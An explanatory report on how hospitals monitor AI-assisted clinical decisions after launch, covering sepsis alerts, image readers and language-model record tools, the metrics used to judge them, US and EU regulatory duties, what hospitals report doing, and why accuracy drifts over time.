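# Monitoring AI-Assisted Clinical Decisions in Hospitals for Safety and Quality

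## AI-assisted clinical decisions and what can be measured about them

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, to read scans, to summarise medical records and to draft orders for tests and drugs. An AI-assisted clinical decision is a decision about a patient's diagnosis or treatment in which a clinician sees or acts on the output of such a tool. Post-deployment monitoring means repeatedly measuring the tool's function, accuracy, use and effects after it enters patient care. Testing before launch cannot replace it because patients and staff differ between hospitals, accuracy can change over time (drift), and clinicians' responses to the tool's output change the records later used to judge whether the tool was right.

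### The main kinds of tool

A risk score condenses a patient's data into a number. Early warning scores mostly use vital signs to predict a transfer to intensive care or death within the next 12 to 48 hours, according to *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support*. Other scores target a single condition, often sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat with early antibiotics and fluids. Epic Systems, which makes the electronic health record used in many US hospitals, supplies a sepsis model that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports Epic's figures for August 2025, when 95 health care organisations with a total of 731 hospitals used the second version of the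 model and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

An image reader takes a scan and returns a mark, a probability or a place in the radiologist's queue. For example, it might move a head scan with a suspected bleed to the top of the queue. Unlike a risk score, which changes all day as new data arrive, an image reader gives one answer per image. The hospital can later score that answer against a ground-truth label taken from a radiologist's final report or a biopsy.

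Scout, which Duke University's health system built and runs, uses a language model to answer a clinician's questions about one patient's record, and links each claim to the note or result behind it. It does not diagnose or recommend treatment. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. Stanford's ChatEHR does similar work, and Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes a single router that logs every call to a language model. Epic says its own chart-summary feature is used more than 16 million times a month. A language model with a broader role may also suggest a diagnosis or treatment, and the physician then has a recommendation to weigh as well as facts to check.

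*AI agents in clinical practice* distinguishes agents from earlier tools, which only produced output for viewing, by their ability to turn information into actions. Oracle (2026) announced an agent that listens to the appointment and drafts orders for laboratory tests, imaging and prescriptions, which the physician reviews and approves, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*. Epic's AI Charting also queues up orders from the conversation, but the company's announcement gives no figure for how often clinicians change or reject them. That figure matters because a draft can influence a decision even when the software doesn't place the order. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends measuring omissions, invented content, the burden of review and the effect of drafts on clinicians' final decisions. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026)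 describes Decision2Care, a research agent that stores the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave to each option, so that a clinician can approve, modify or reject the proposed order. Its developers have so far tested it only on past cases.

### One sepsis alert, from the data to the patient

Electronic health records keep audit logs, which are timestamped lists of activity in the record. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) points out that these logs do not capture the use of AI models. It proposes a standard called MedLog, with one record for each run of a model. Each record has nine fields: header, model, user, target (usually the patient), inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. If an input is too large to copy, such as a scan, the record holds an identifier that staff can use to retrieve it.

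A sepsis alert at the University of California San Diego shows what such records can and cannot contain. The deep-learning model behind it, COMPOSER, went live in two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers the alert's first five months.

**Input data.** Every hour the software pulled vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications from each patient's record. A dashboard compared the median of every input with limits taken from the training data. That check would catch a broken laboratory feed, but it could easily miss a stale value in one patient's chart. Noori and colleagues saw the effect of stale values when they logged BEACON, a model that warns of organ failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. Among patients who deteriorated within eight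 hours, the predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. A doctor could easily mistake the falling score for improvement, and only a log that records the age of each measurement as well as its value will expose the fault.

**Output.** COMPOSER estimated the risk of sepsis in the next four hours and wrote the score and the main reasons for it into the patient's record. When the data differed too much from its training data, it returned "indeterminate". The log needs to include these results so that the hospital knows how many patients had no usable prediction. That number can be large. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its model's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, this rule removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases from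 the analysis. With a language model, omissions can be hard to detect from the log. Scout's log links each task to a user, a patient, a response and a set of citations, but a summary that leaves out a drug allergy looks as complete there as one that includes it.

**What the clinician saw.** The hospital sent the alert to nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once. The alert appeared only when a nurse opened the patient's chart. It did not appear if staff had already started the sepsis treatment bundle, and after a nurse responded, it was suppressed for 8 or 12 hours, depending on the response. A high score in the record therefore doesn't prove that anyone saw a warning. Even a record that the alert reached the screen doesn't show that the nurse read it. MedLog's output field has the same limit because it records the output that users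 were meant to see.

**What the clinician did.** The nurse could choose "no infection suspected", "sepsis treatment/workup in progress" or "will notify MD immediately". Nurses chose the last for over half of the alerts and closed about 5.9% without an answer. The click records only an intention, so the hospital has to link it to messages and order times to learn whether a physician heard about the patient and what the physician then did. Boussina and colleagues linked the clicks to antibiotic times. For an 80-year-old man with a given level of illness, they estimated by regression that antibiotics came 7.7 hours after triage if the nurse chose to notify the physician and 14.5 hours after if the nurse suspected no infection. But nurses chose after looking at the patient, and patients who looked infected would probably have had antibiotics sooner anyway. The Bern data have a similar problem.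 Staff ordered a lactate test (a blood test for failing circulation) within four hours of 74% of alarms and 60% of comparison times, but Noori and colleagues caution that the patient's decline may have prompted both the alarm and the test.

**What happened to the patient.** Monitoring here needs both process measures, which record what staff did for the patient (such as giving antibiotics within three hours), and outcome measures, which record what happened to the patient (such as death or survival). After the alert launched at San Diego, staff completed the sepsis bundle for 53.4% of patients with sepsis, compared with a forecast of 48.4% without the alert. Hospital mortality among these patients was 9.5%, compared with a forecast of 11.4%. Mortality before launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was 0.8 percentage points. The rest of the reported 1.9-point benefit depends on a statistical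 model's estimate that mortality would have risen without the alert. The researchers had no department without the alert to compare over the same months. They also did not measure the effect on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

The sepsis label itself can miss cases. The San Diego team counted a patient as septic only if staff had drawn a blood culture and given at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. If everyone missed a patient's infection, the team could not count that patient as septic, or record that the alert had failed. Wong and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their study. They add that an alert may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that define a case, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. They found that sepsis rates did not change after launch at any of the four sites, which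 makes a large effect of this sort less likely.

### The basic metrics

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients, of whom 500 develop sepsis, and runs a model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
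| Alert | 300 | 950 | 1,250 |
| No alert | 200 | 8,550 | 8,750 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which here is 300 out of 1,250, or 24%. About three in four alerts are false, even though the model correctly classifies 90% of patients without sepsis, because those patients outnumber patients with sepsis by 19 to 1. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a model that never raised an alert would classify 95% of patients correctly, compared with 88.5% for this model.

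With prevalence as the share of patients who have the condition, the general formula is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If only 2% of admissions had sepsis, the same model would have a positive predictive value of 11%. Wong and colleagues observed this effect in real hospitals. When they set the threshold of Epic's second model to give 60% sensitivity at each of four health systems, specificity ranged from 83% to 96% and positive predictive value from 13% to 26%. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest specificity but a positive predictive value of only 20%, because sepsis was rare there. The score that produced 60% sensitivity varied from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a threshold copied from a neighbouring hospital may give quite different results.

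These figures also depend on whether one counts admissions or predictions. The worked example counts each admission once, but Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays both ways. Using the highest score for each stay gave a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Checking every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave a value of about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The second count is closer to what a nurse on shift experiences. Both measures are valid, but a vendor and a hospital will report different figures for the same software if they use different ones.

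Many evaluations report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. AUC measures only ranking. *AI Monitoring*, a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a heart-failure readmission model that met the usual AUC standard even though most of its high-risk flags were wrong. The problem emerged when an oversight committee asked how often the flags were correct. The way a hospital delivers alerts can also change the AUC. In the hourly analysis by Tuttle and colleagues, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when they simulated muting the alert for eight hours after each firing, probably because early false alarms silenced the tool just before sepsis began.

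Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the event. A tool can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, and its calibration can be acceptable on average but bad for one group. Noori and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve treatment decisions, from a model at Mount Sinai in New York that predicts missed appointments. The model predicted that 31.7% of patients with evening appointments would not come, but 58.5% did not. Those appointments made up 0.07% of all predictions, too few for the error to show in an overall figure.

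The override rate is the share of AI recommendations or alerts that clinicians reject or dismiss. It is easy to compute but hard to interpret. In the worked example, perfect clinicians would dismiss all 950 false alerts and act on all 300 true ones, for an override rate of 76%. Clinicians who dismissed 76% of alerts at random would have the same rate but would miss about 228 patients with sepsis. A low rate may reflect a good tool or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Interpreting the override rate therefore requires ground-truth labels that show which alerts were correct.

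Few publications report process measures, despite their importance. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, charted 275 publications and found workflow or process measures in 13. Part of the reason may be the work of collecting them. The US sepsis measure, SEP-1, requires a 63-step review of each patient's chart. A language model has been tried for that review in San Diego, and Noori and colleagues recorded its repeated answers to the same questions. The answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% of the time on whether the patient had an infection. Answers that agree can still be wrong, but when answers to a yes-or-no question conflict, at least one must be wrong.

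### The model, its use and the quality of care

Hospitals can monitor the AI model, clinicians' use of it, and the quality of care. IHI makes nearly the same distinction among statistical performance, user adoption and outcome performance. People often mistake a measurement of one for a measurement of another.

Epic's first sepsis model had a reported success rate of 87% in identifying high-risk patients, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, but this fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. The model took antibiotic orders as an input, so a good part of its apparent accuracy came from the judgment of the doctors who had placed them. When Wong and colleagues tested the second version in a similar way, its AUC dropped only slightly, from a range of 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

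Use of a tool is also easy to mistake for benefit. With TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* notes that nobody randomised the clinicians' response. Patients whose doctors answer quickly may also be getting more attentive care in other ways. Scout's 80,465 tasks are evidence that clinicians wanted the tool. An earlier randomised trial found that it cut the time a task took by 37.6%, but Yeh and colleagues did not study clinical outcomes.

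Outcomes are weak evidence about a model on its own. COMPOSER ran in both San Diego emergency departments, and mortality fell significantly in one but did not change significantly in the other. The difference may be due to the patients, the staff or chance.

Several parties want these measurements, for different reasons. The developer builds the tool and needs to know whether it still works, but often lacks access to patient outcomes. The hospital sets the alert threshold, decides who receives the alerts and holds the patient records. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices and decides whether a tool that counts as one may be sold. An accreditor, such as the Joint Commission, inspects hospitals against its own safety and quality standards. The payer, either a public programme such as Medicare or a private insurer, can tie part of its payment for care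 to measured results.

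## What regulators and accreditors ask for, and what hospitals report doing

The companies that make AI tools have most of the legal duties to monitor them. US federal rules largely leave routine checks of a tool's accuracy to each hospital's judgment. European Union law sets monitoring duties for hospitals, but for AI in medical devices those duties don't apply until August 2028. The table lists the main instruments as of early December 2026.

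| Instrument | Who it applies to | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reporting rules | Device makers and hospitals | Reports of deaths and serious injuries; makers also report malfunctions | Binding |
| FDA guidance on decision-support software | Software developers | Nothing to monitor; it explains which software counts as a device | Nonbinding reading of a binding statute |
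| HTI-1 rule | Developers of certified health record software | Information about the predictive tools they supply | Binding unless a final HTI-5 rule withdraws it |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Hospitals | Ongoing quality monitoring, among other things | Voluntary |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Device makers | Surveillance of devices after sale | Binding |
| EU AI Act, provider duties | Makers of high-risk AI | Logging and post-market monitoring | Binding from 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
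| EU AI Act, deployer duties | Hospitals that use high-risk AI | Human oversight, monitoring in use, keeping logs | Binding from 2 August 2028 for medical devices |

### Which software the FDA regulates

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Under the FDA's current interpretation, set out in its guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), software is excluded only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern of repeated measurements. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as single test results, notes and published guidelines. It must give a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing that person's judgment. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each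 recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

Most of the tools described so far are easy to classify. An image reader is a device because it analyses an image, even if it only reorders the radiologist's queue. The FDA's list of devices also includes any software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm, and software that looks for deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings. COMPOSER and Epic's sepsis model are both devices by that description. Software that can fall outside the definition includes patient summaries, so there is a stronger case for exempting a record-search tool like Scout.

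Urgency matters because a clinician with minutes to act probably won't have time to check the software's reasoning. Software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can go unregulated, but software that uses the same inputs to predict an event in the next 24 hours cannot. The 2026 revision loosened the test in other ways. According to the National Law Review, the FDA no longer treats time-critical use as a reason to fail the third criterion, although it still considers it under the fourth. The agency also said it would not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic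 use.

This line is a poor guide for monitoring because it depends on the kind of data, the urgency and whether the clinician can check the reasoning, none of which determines how fast a tool goes out of date. An antibiotic recommender can become wrong as resistance spreads among local bacteria, yet its developer may not have to send the FDA any reports about it. The fourth criterion also concerns what the developer intends. A physician with 15 patients may accept a recommendation without reading it, even if the tool provides every means of checking it.

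Tools that hospitals build for themselves are hard to classify as either regulated or unregulated. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has argued that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated.

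### What the FDA asks for after a device is on sale

Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the maker, and device-related serious injuries to the maker. These rules work for a pump that stops, but work badly for a sepsis model whose sensitivity falls from 60% to 45%, because nothing visibly breaks and a patient the model missed looks like any other patient who became septic. The American Hospital Association (2025), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, complained in a letter to the FDA that the reporting form has categories for malfunction, injury and death but no field for an unstable algorithm or for a mismatch between the training data and the patients a hospital serves.

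The association was answering the FDA's *Request For Public Comment*, which closed on 1 December 2025. The agency acknowledged that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, methods not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions. It asked which metrics people use in practice, where the data come from, what prompts further evaluation, how they balance human review with automated checks, and how clinicians' habits affect performance over time. The request created no duties, and the FDA described it as a basis for discussion, not draft or final guidance.

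In its reply, the association supported monitoring and wanted vendors to be responsible for it. It proposed requirements for manufacturers ranging from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, depending on a device's risk class. Standards for vendors would set performance metrics, thresholds for further evaluation and rules for telling users how a tool is performing. More than 96% of AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Manufacturers generally have to file again to add new uses. The association suggested letting those that submit detailed monitoring plans cover more uses with fewer applications.

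The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI covers monitoring after sale, among other topics (FDA, 2026). It drew more than 500 comments and conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. AI guidance is on the agency's priority list for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The most concrete step so far is an FDA contract with ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December and has also expanded its own problem-reporting network to cover AI errors. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes an advisory group of US hospitals, about a year of data from devices in use, and public dashboards. Recruitment of hospitals runs to March 2027, so results will take some time. The hospitals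 that volunteer may also be the ones with the staff to collect good data. If so, the dashboards would show how devices perform under better supervision than most devices get.

### Record software and accreditation

A different federal office certifies electronic health record software. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* that the office's HTI-1 rule requires transparency about predictive decision-support tools. The rule applies to developers of certified software and covers the predictive tools they supply with it. Hospitals should be able to see, among other things, what data went into a model and how its developer checks its validity over time. The rule is useful because it covers tools that the FDA does not treat as devices. But the duty is to disclose, so a developer can meet it by accurately describing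 a weak monitoring process.

In December 2025 the office proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove these disclosure requirements as part of a wider cut in certification rules. HTI-1 still binds developers until a final rule withdraws it. If that happens, a hospital that wants the information will have to ask for it in its contract. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a 25-bed hospital has much less bargaining power.

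The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Its seven elements include a governance structure, ongoing quality monitoring, assessment of risk and bias, and confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance is voluntary and added no accreditation requirements when it was issued. The two organizations also announced plans for more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. Certification could give hospitals a reason to put someone in charge of monitoring, but whether it improves the monitoring depends on what inspectors examine. A record showing that a hospital found a tool to be failing and switched it off is much stronger evidence of effective monitoring than a written policy, which is easy to produce.

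Conteh and colleagues found that the standards of the FDA, the health-IT office and Medicare's administrators were inconsistent and poorly suited to AI that changes. They named surveillance after launch as one of four main gaps. The evidence is thin, since only 22 of the 1,065 records they identified met their criteria. No single agency follows a tool from design to daily use, so it is easy to miss gaps between agencies even when each has done its part.

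### The European duties and their dates

European device law covers much of the same software. Khan and Saeed (2026) explain in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that software which informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is a class IIa device by default, and class III if an error could cause death. Under the AI Act, an AI device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for class IIa and above.

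Under the Act, a company that places a high-risk AI system on the market (the "provider") must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable and representative data, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and run a post-market monitoring system. Khan and Saeed interpret the logging requirement as covering model versions, inputs, outputs, user interactions and overrides. Such a log would include much of the information called for in the MedLog proposal.

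A hospital that uses the system is a deployer, and Article 26 of the Act sets out its duties. It must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Under the Act, deployers are also expected to give providers information about performance, which could supply some of the outcome data developers often lack. But hospitals base their monitoring on the provider's instructions, so if those are vague, the monitoring probably will be too.

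None of these high-risk duties yet applies to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July after delays in the technical standards that providers need to comply. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new date for high-risk AI in regulated products as 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Some stand-alone systems, including those that prioritise emergency calls, come under the rules earlier, on 2 December 2027. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the European Commission may also limit AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones, so the duties that take effect in 2028 could be narrower than those in the current text.

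In the meantime, the Medical Device Regulation requires device makers to carry out surveillance, and European hospitals that deploy AI must comply with a provision on staff training. The Omnibus softened that provision. Hospitals previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to support staff learning.

People in Europe also disagree about which software device law should cover. Khan and Saeed discuss software that moves head scans with a suspected bleed to the front of the queue. Its maker calls it a workflow tool, and it might escape device law if that description decides its status. Khan and Saeed argue for considering foreseeable use, because radiologists will come to rely on the flag, and scans with bleeds that the software misses will wait longer. This reading seems better for patients, although it leaves companies less certain whether the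 law covers their software. The dispute doesn't arise under the FDA's rule on images, which treats any software that analyses a scan for a medical purpose as a device.

### What hospitals say they do

In a national survey, 58.1% of US hospitals reported doing post-implementation monitoring in 2024. Unless a survey asks how many tools a hospital checks, how often, and against which ground-truth labels, a hospital that reviews every model monthly and one that reviewed a single model once can both truthfully answer yes. The person who fills in the form may also know the hospital's monitoring policy better than what staff do in practice.

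The other 41.9% are also hard to interpret. The American Hospital Association says that many rural, critical access and other safety-net hospitals have not deployed AI tools because they lack the staff and money to govern them. (Critical access hospitals are small, mostly rural hospitals with a special Medicare status.) If a survey groups hospitals that have no AI with hospitals that use AI but don't monitor it, the total will combine lack of access with lack of oversight. This will distort comparisons between urban and rural hospitals most.

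Published accounts of individual deployments probably understate serious monitoring, whereas the survey probably overstates it. A review of 12 deployments, reported in November 2026, found no descriptions of formal, ongoing oversight by clinicians. However, a team reporting on a model's accuracy may not mention a committee that meets every month to discuss the model. Neither the survey nor the review gives a rate that a regulator could rely on.

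Interviews give more detail than a "yes" about what hospitals do. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 people for 30 to 60 minutes each: ten clinical informaticists, five legal and ethics experts, three clinicians and three computer scientists. Nearly all described drift or problems with data and model design, but none described a well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining AI tools, even at large academic centres that were building their own.

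The chief medical informatics officer of a major academic centre recalled that about five years earlier nobody monitored anything. The centre's first rule was to check each model at least once a year. Another informaticist described putting a tool into use and later comparing its overall performance with the published figures. Both hospitals could answer yes if a survey asked whether they monitor their AI tools, but a model that failed the week after its annual check could run for most of a year before anyone noticed.

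One computer scientist had seen a failure of about that length at an institution where they had worked in the IT department. The laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, and the problem was discovered only because a researcher thought the data made no sense. A sepsis model uses this kind of result as input, although the laboratory system itself was not an AI tool.

When Owens and colleagues asked who should monitor AI tools, people tended to name someone else. A machine-learning researcher doubted that it was a researcher's job, and thought hospital IT teams were too busy with old software to take it on. Others said that IT departments do not recalibrate models. A legal expert doubted that physicians would catch the errors, and compared relying on them to a soccer team sending everyone off the field except the goalie. Staff turnover adds to the problem, because junior engineers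 learn how a model works and then leave for better-paid jobs. Owens and colleagues call the result a "responsibility vacuum," in which many people are involved with a tool but nobody is responsible for maintaining it.

They go further and argue that ignorance can benefit a hospital, because it may avoid liability for failures it doesn't look for. The interviews support part of this. Participants said that colleagues knew about bias and drift but feared being left behind. This shows that hospitals put speed first, but not that they chose not to know. Showing that would require evidence about decisions, such as a hospital turning down a monitoring system on legal advice.

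Everyone interviewed did some academic research, so the study provides little direct evidence about small community hospitals, where resources for monitoring are probably scarcer. The researchers also recruited participants through personal contacts and referrals, which may have favoured people already worried about maintenance. Twenty-one interviews can show that the vacuum exists and how it arises, but not how common it is.

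Hospitals can address some of the gaps in regulation before they buy anything. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Khan and Saeed recommend a written agreement that divides monitoring and reporting between hospital and vendor, and requires the vendor to give notice when it updates the underlying model. One of the informaticists Owens and colleagues interviewed wanted to borrow from laboratory regulation, which requires US hospital laboratories to validate even FDA-approved tests locally and appoint a director who is responsible for them. A similar requirement for AI would at least let inspectors identify who is responsible for it.

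### Every tool, or only the risky ones

One reason to monitor every tool is that people mostly found failures by chance, according to the interviews. A nurse may notice that a tool worked badly for one patient, and another nurse may notice the same thing months later, without either knowing that the cases form a pattern. If a hospital wrongly decides in advance that a tool is too safe to monitor, it will discover the mistake only by chance. Some participants therefore wanted something like a car's service manual, with set intervals for checking every model for drift.

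The American Hospital Association argues that monitoring should focus on higher-risk tools because hospitals have limited time, staff and money, and monitoring low-risk tools leaves less of these for dangerous ones. It asked the FDA to clarify that monitoring standards would not apply to administrative AI or to decision-support software outside the device definition. It noted that hospitals sometimes build such software for a particular problem and use it for only six months or so, and that new requirements might delay the tool for much of that time.

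The association has an interest here because its members would bear much of the cost, but the cost is real. If a hospital runs 40 tools and a proper review of each takes an analyst two days, reviewing them all every quarter would take 320 working days a year, more than one full-time job. Reviewing the ten riskiest every quarter and the other 30 once a year would take 140 days.

The weaker part of the association's argument is that it asks for a risk-based approach but exempts a legal category, which doesn't correspond to risk. Under the FDA's policy, a hospital could monitor its sepsis alert closely and its antibiotic recommender not at all, although a wrong antibiotic can also kill a patient. A tool's unpredictability is separate from both its risk and its legal category. A language model that summarises charts may fall outside device regulation, but its supplier can retrain it at any time,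 and its summaries may change without the hospital doing anything.

A sensible compromise is to give every tool a minimum level of checking and reserve the labor-intensive work for tools that are risky or unpredictable. The minimum can be largely automatic. It would cover whether the input data still arrive and look normal, how many outputs the tool produces, and whether its version has changed. None of this requires a ground-truth label or a clinician's time, and a check on the input data might well have caught the laboratory fault within days. But staff would still have to review charts or wait for outcomes to learn whether a tool's advice was right.

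Small and rural hospitals may struggle to do even this much. A participant interviewed by Owens and colleagues said that developers monitor a model at a large academic system and have "no idea" how it performs at a community centre in southern Idaho. The hospital association wants federal agencies to offer training, technical help and possibly grants, and wants vendors to do the monitoring. Vendors could take over most of the automatic checks, but to judge accuracy they would still need outcomes from the small hospital, which may have too few cases of any one condition to show whether a model works there. Pooling data from many similar hospitals would help with both problems, and the ECRI programme could do this if it recruits enough small hospitals.

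## Why accuracy changes after launch, and why the change is hard to measure

A tool's accuracy can fall after launch because the hospital's patients, equipment or treatments have changed, or because the vendor has changed the software. Measured accuracy can also fall while the tool works as before. For example, if an alert prompts staff to prevent the illness it predicted, the prediction may be counted as wrong. Telling these causes apart takes more patients and better records of their outcomes than many hospitals have.

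### What changes after launch

Statisticians sort drift by what happens to a tool's inputs (X) and to the outcome it predicts (Y). In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, for example because the population ages, but patients with the same inputs keep the same risk, so P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does in winter, but patients who have it look the same as before, so P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. In concept drift, patients with the same inputs have a different risk than before, for example because of new clinical guidelines, so P(Y | X) changes. Real events often combine these types. The examples are from *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

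COVID-19 changed the patient mix at US hospitals within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from Epic's sepsis model before and after each health system's first COVID case. The share of inpatients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after. Part of the rise came from a smaller denominator, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and had 35% fewer inpatients. But the daily number of alerts also rose by 43%, and the University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial infection.

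An AI image reader's results depend on the machine that takes the image. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 examinations from five UK screening services. The AI recommended recall (calling the woman back for more tests) for 10.9% of women examined on one manufacturer's newer machines and 6.3% on its older ones. The two groups were made up of different women, which may explain some of the gap. Upgrading the software on an existing machine can have a similar effect. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes an image-processing upgrade that made a barely visible difference to people, but after it an AI reader recalled several times as many women until staff reset its threshold. The audit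 covered 498 UK mammography systems and found between two and seven software versions in use for each model of machine. Setting a separate threshold for each device helps, and in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* it cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. But this only works if the people who upgrade the scanners tell the people who monitor the AI about the changes.

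Changes in how a hospital records data can also make a model less accurate. A creatinine level (a blood test of kidney function) of 1.0 milligrams per decilitre equals about 88 micromoles per litre, so a model that expects the first unit and receives the second would treat almost every patient as having kidney failure. Staff would probably notice that within a day. One example Dolin and colleagues list is a new laboratory method for troponin, a marker of heart damage, which staff could more easily miss if its results look plausible but aren't comparable with the old ones.

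Changes in treatment can change the outcomes of patients whose inputs look the same. If surgeons adopt a technique that causes fewer complications, a model trained on older operations will overstate the risk. This kind of drift can leave a model's ranking of patients intact. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models' ranking of patients stayed stable, but their calibration worsened as the injury rate and the links between inputs and outcome changed. A hospital that tracked only AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed the problem. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives an idea of how large drift can be over a decade. It tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. For every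 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. The comparison does not separate the effect of treatment from the effects of everything else that changed in those years.

A vendor can also change the model itself. If the vendor announces the change, a hospital can run both versions on the same cases. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, did this with two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography reader, on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, and to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25.2%. Among the cancers, 58 rose to the highest score and 11 dropped below it. A hospital that tracked only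 the share of examinations with the highest score would have seen almost none of this, because that share rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

Vendors do not always announce changes to the language models that hospitals use as an online service. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the vendor changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, where the vendor replaces or removes the model offered under a given name. In both cases an earlier audit no longer describes the model in use, and a reader cannot tell from the audit that it is out of date. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that a hospital's compliance documents may then describe software the hospital no longer runs.

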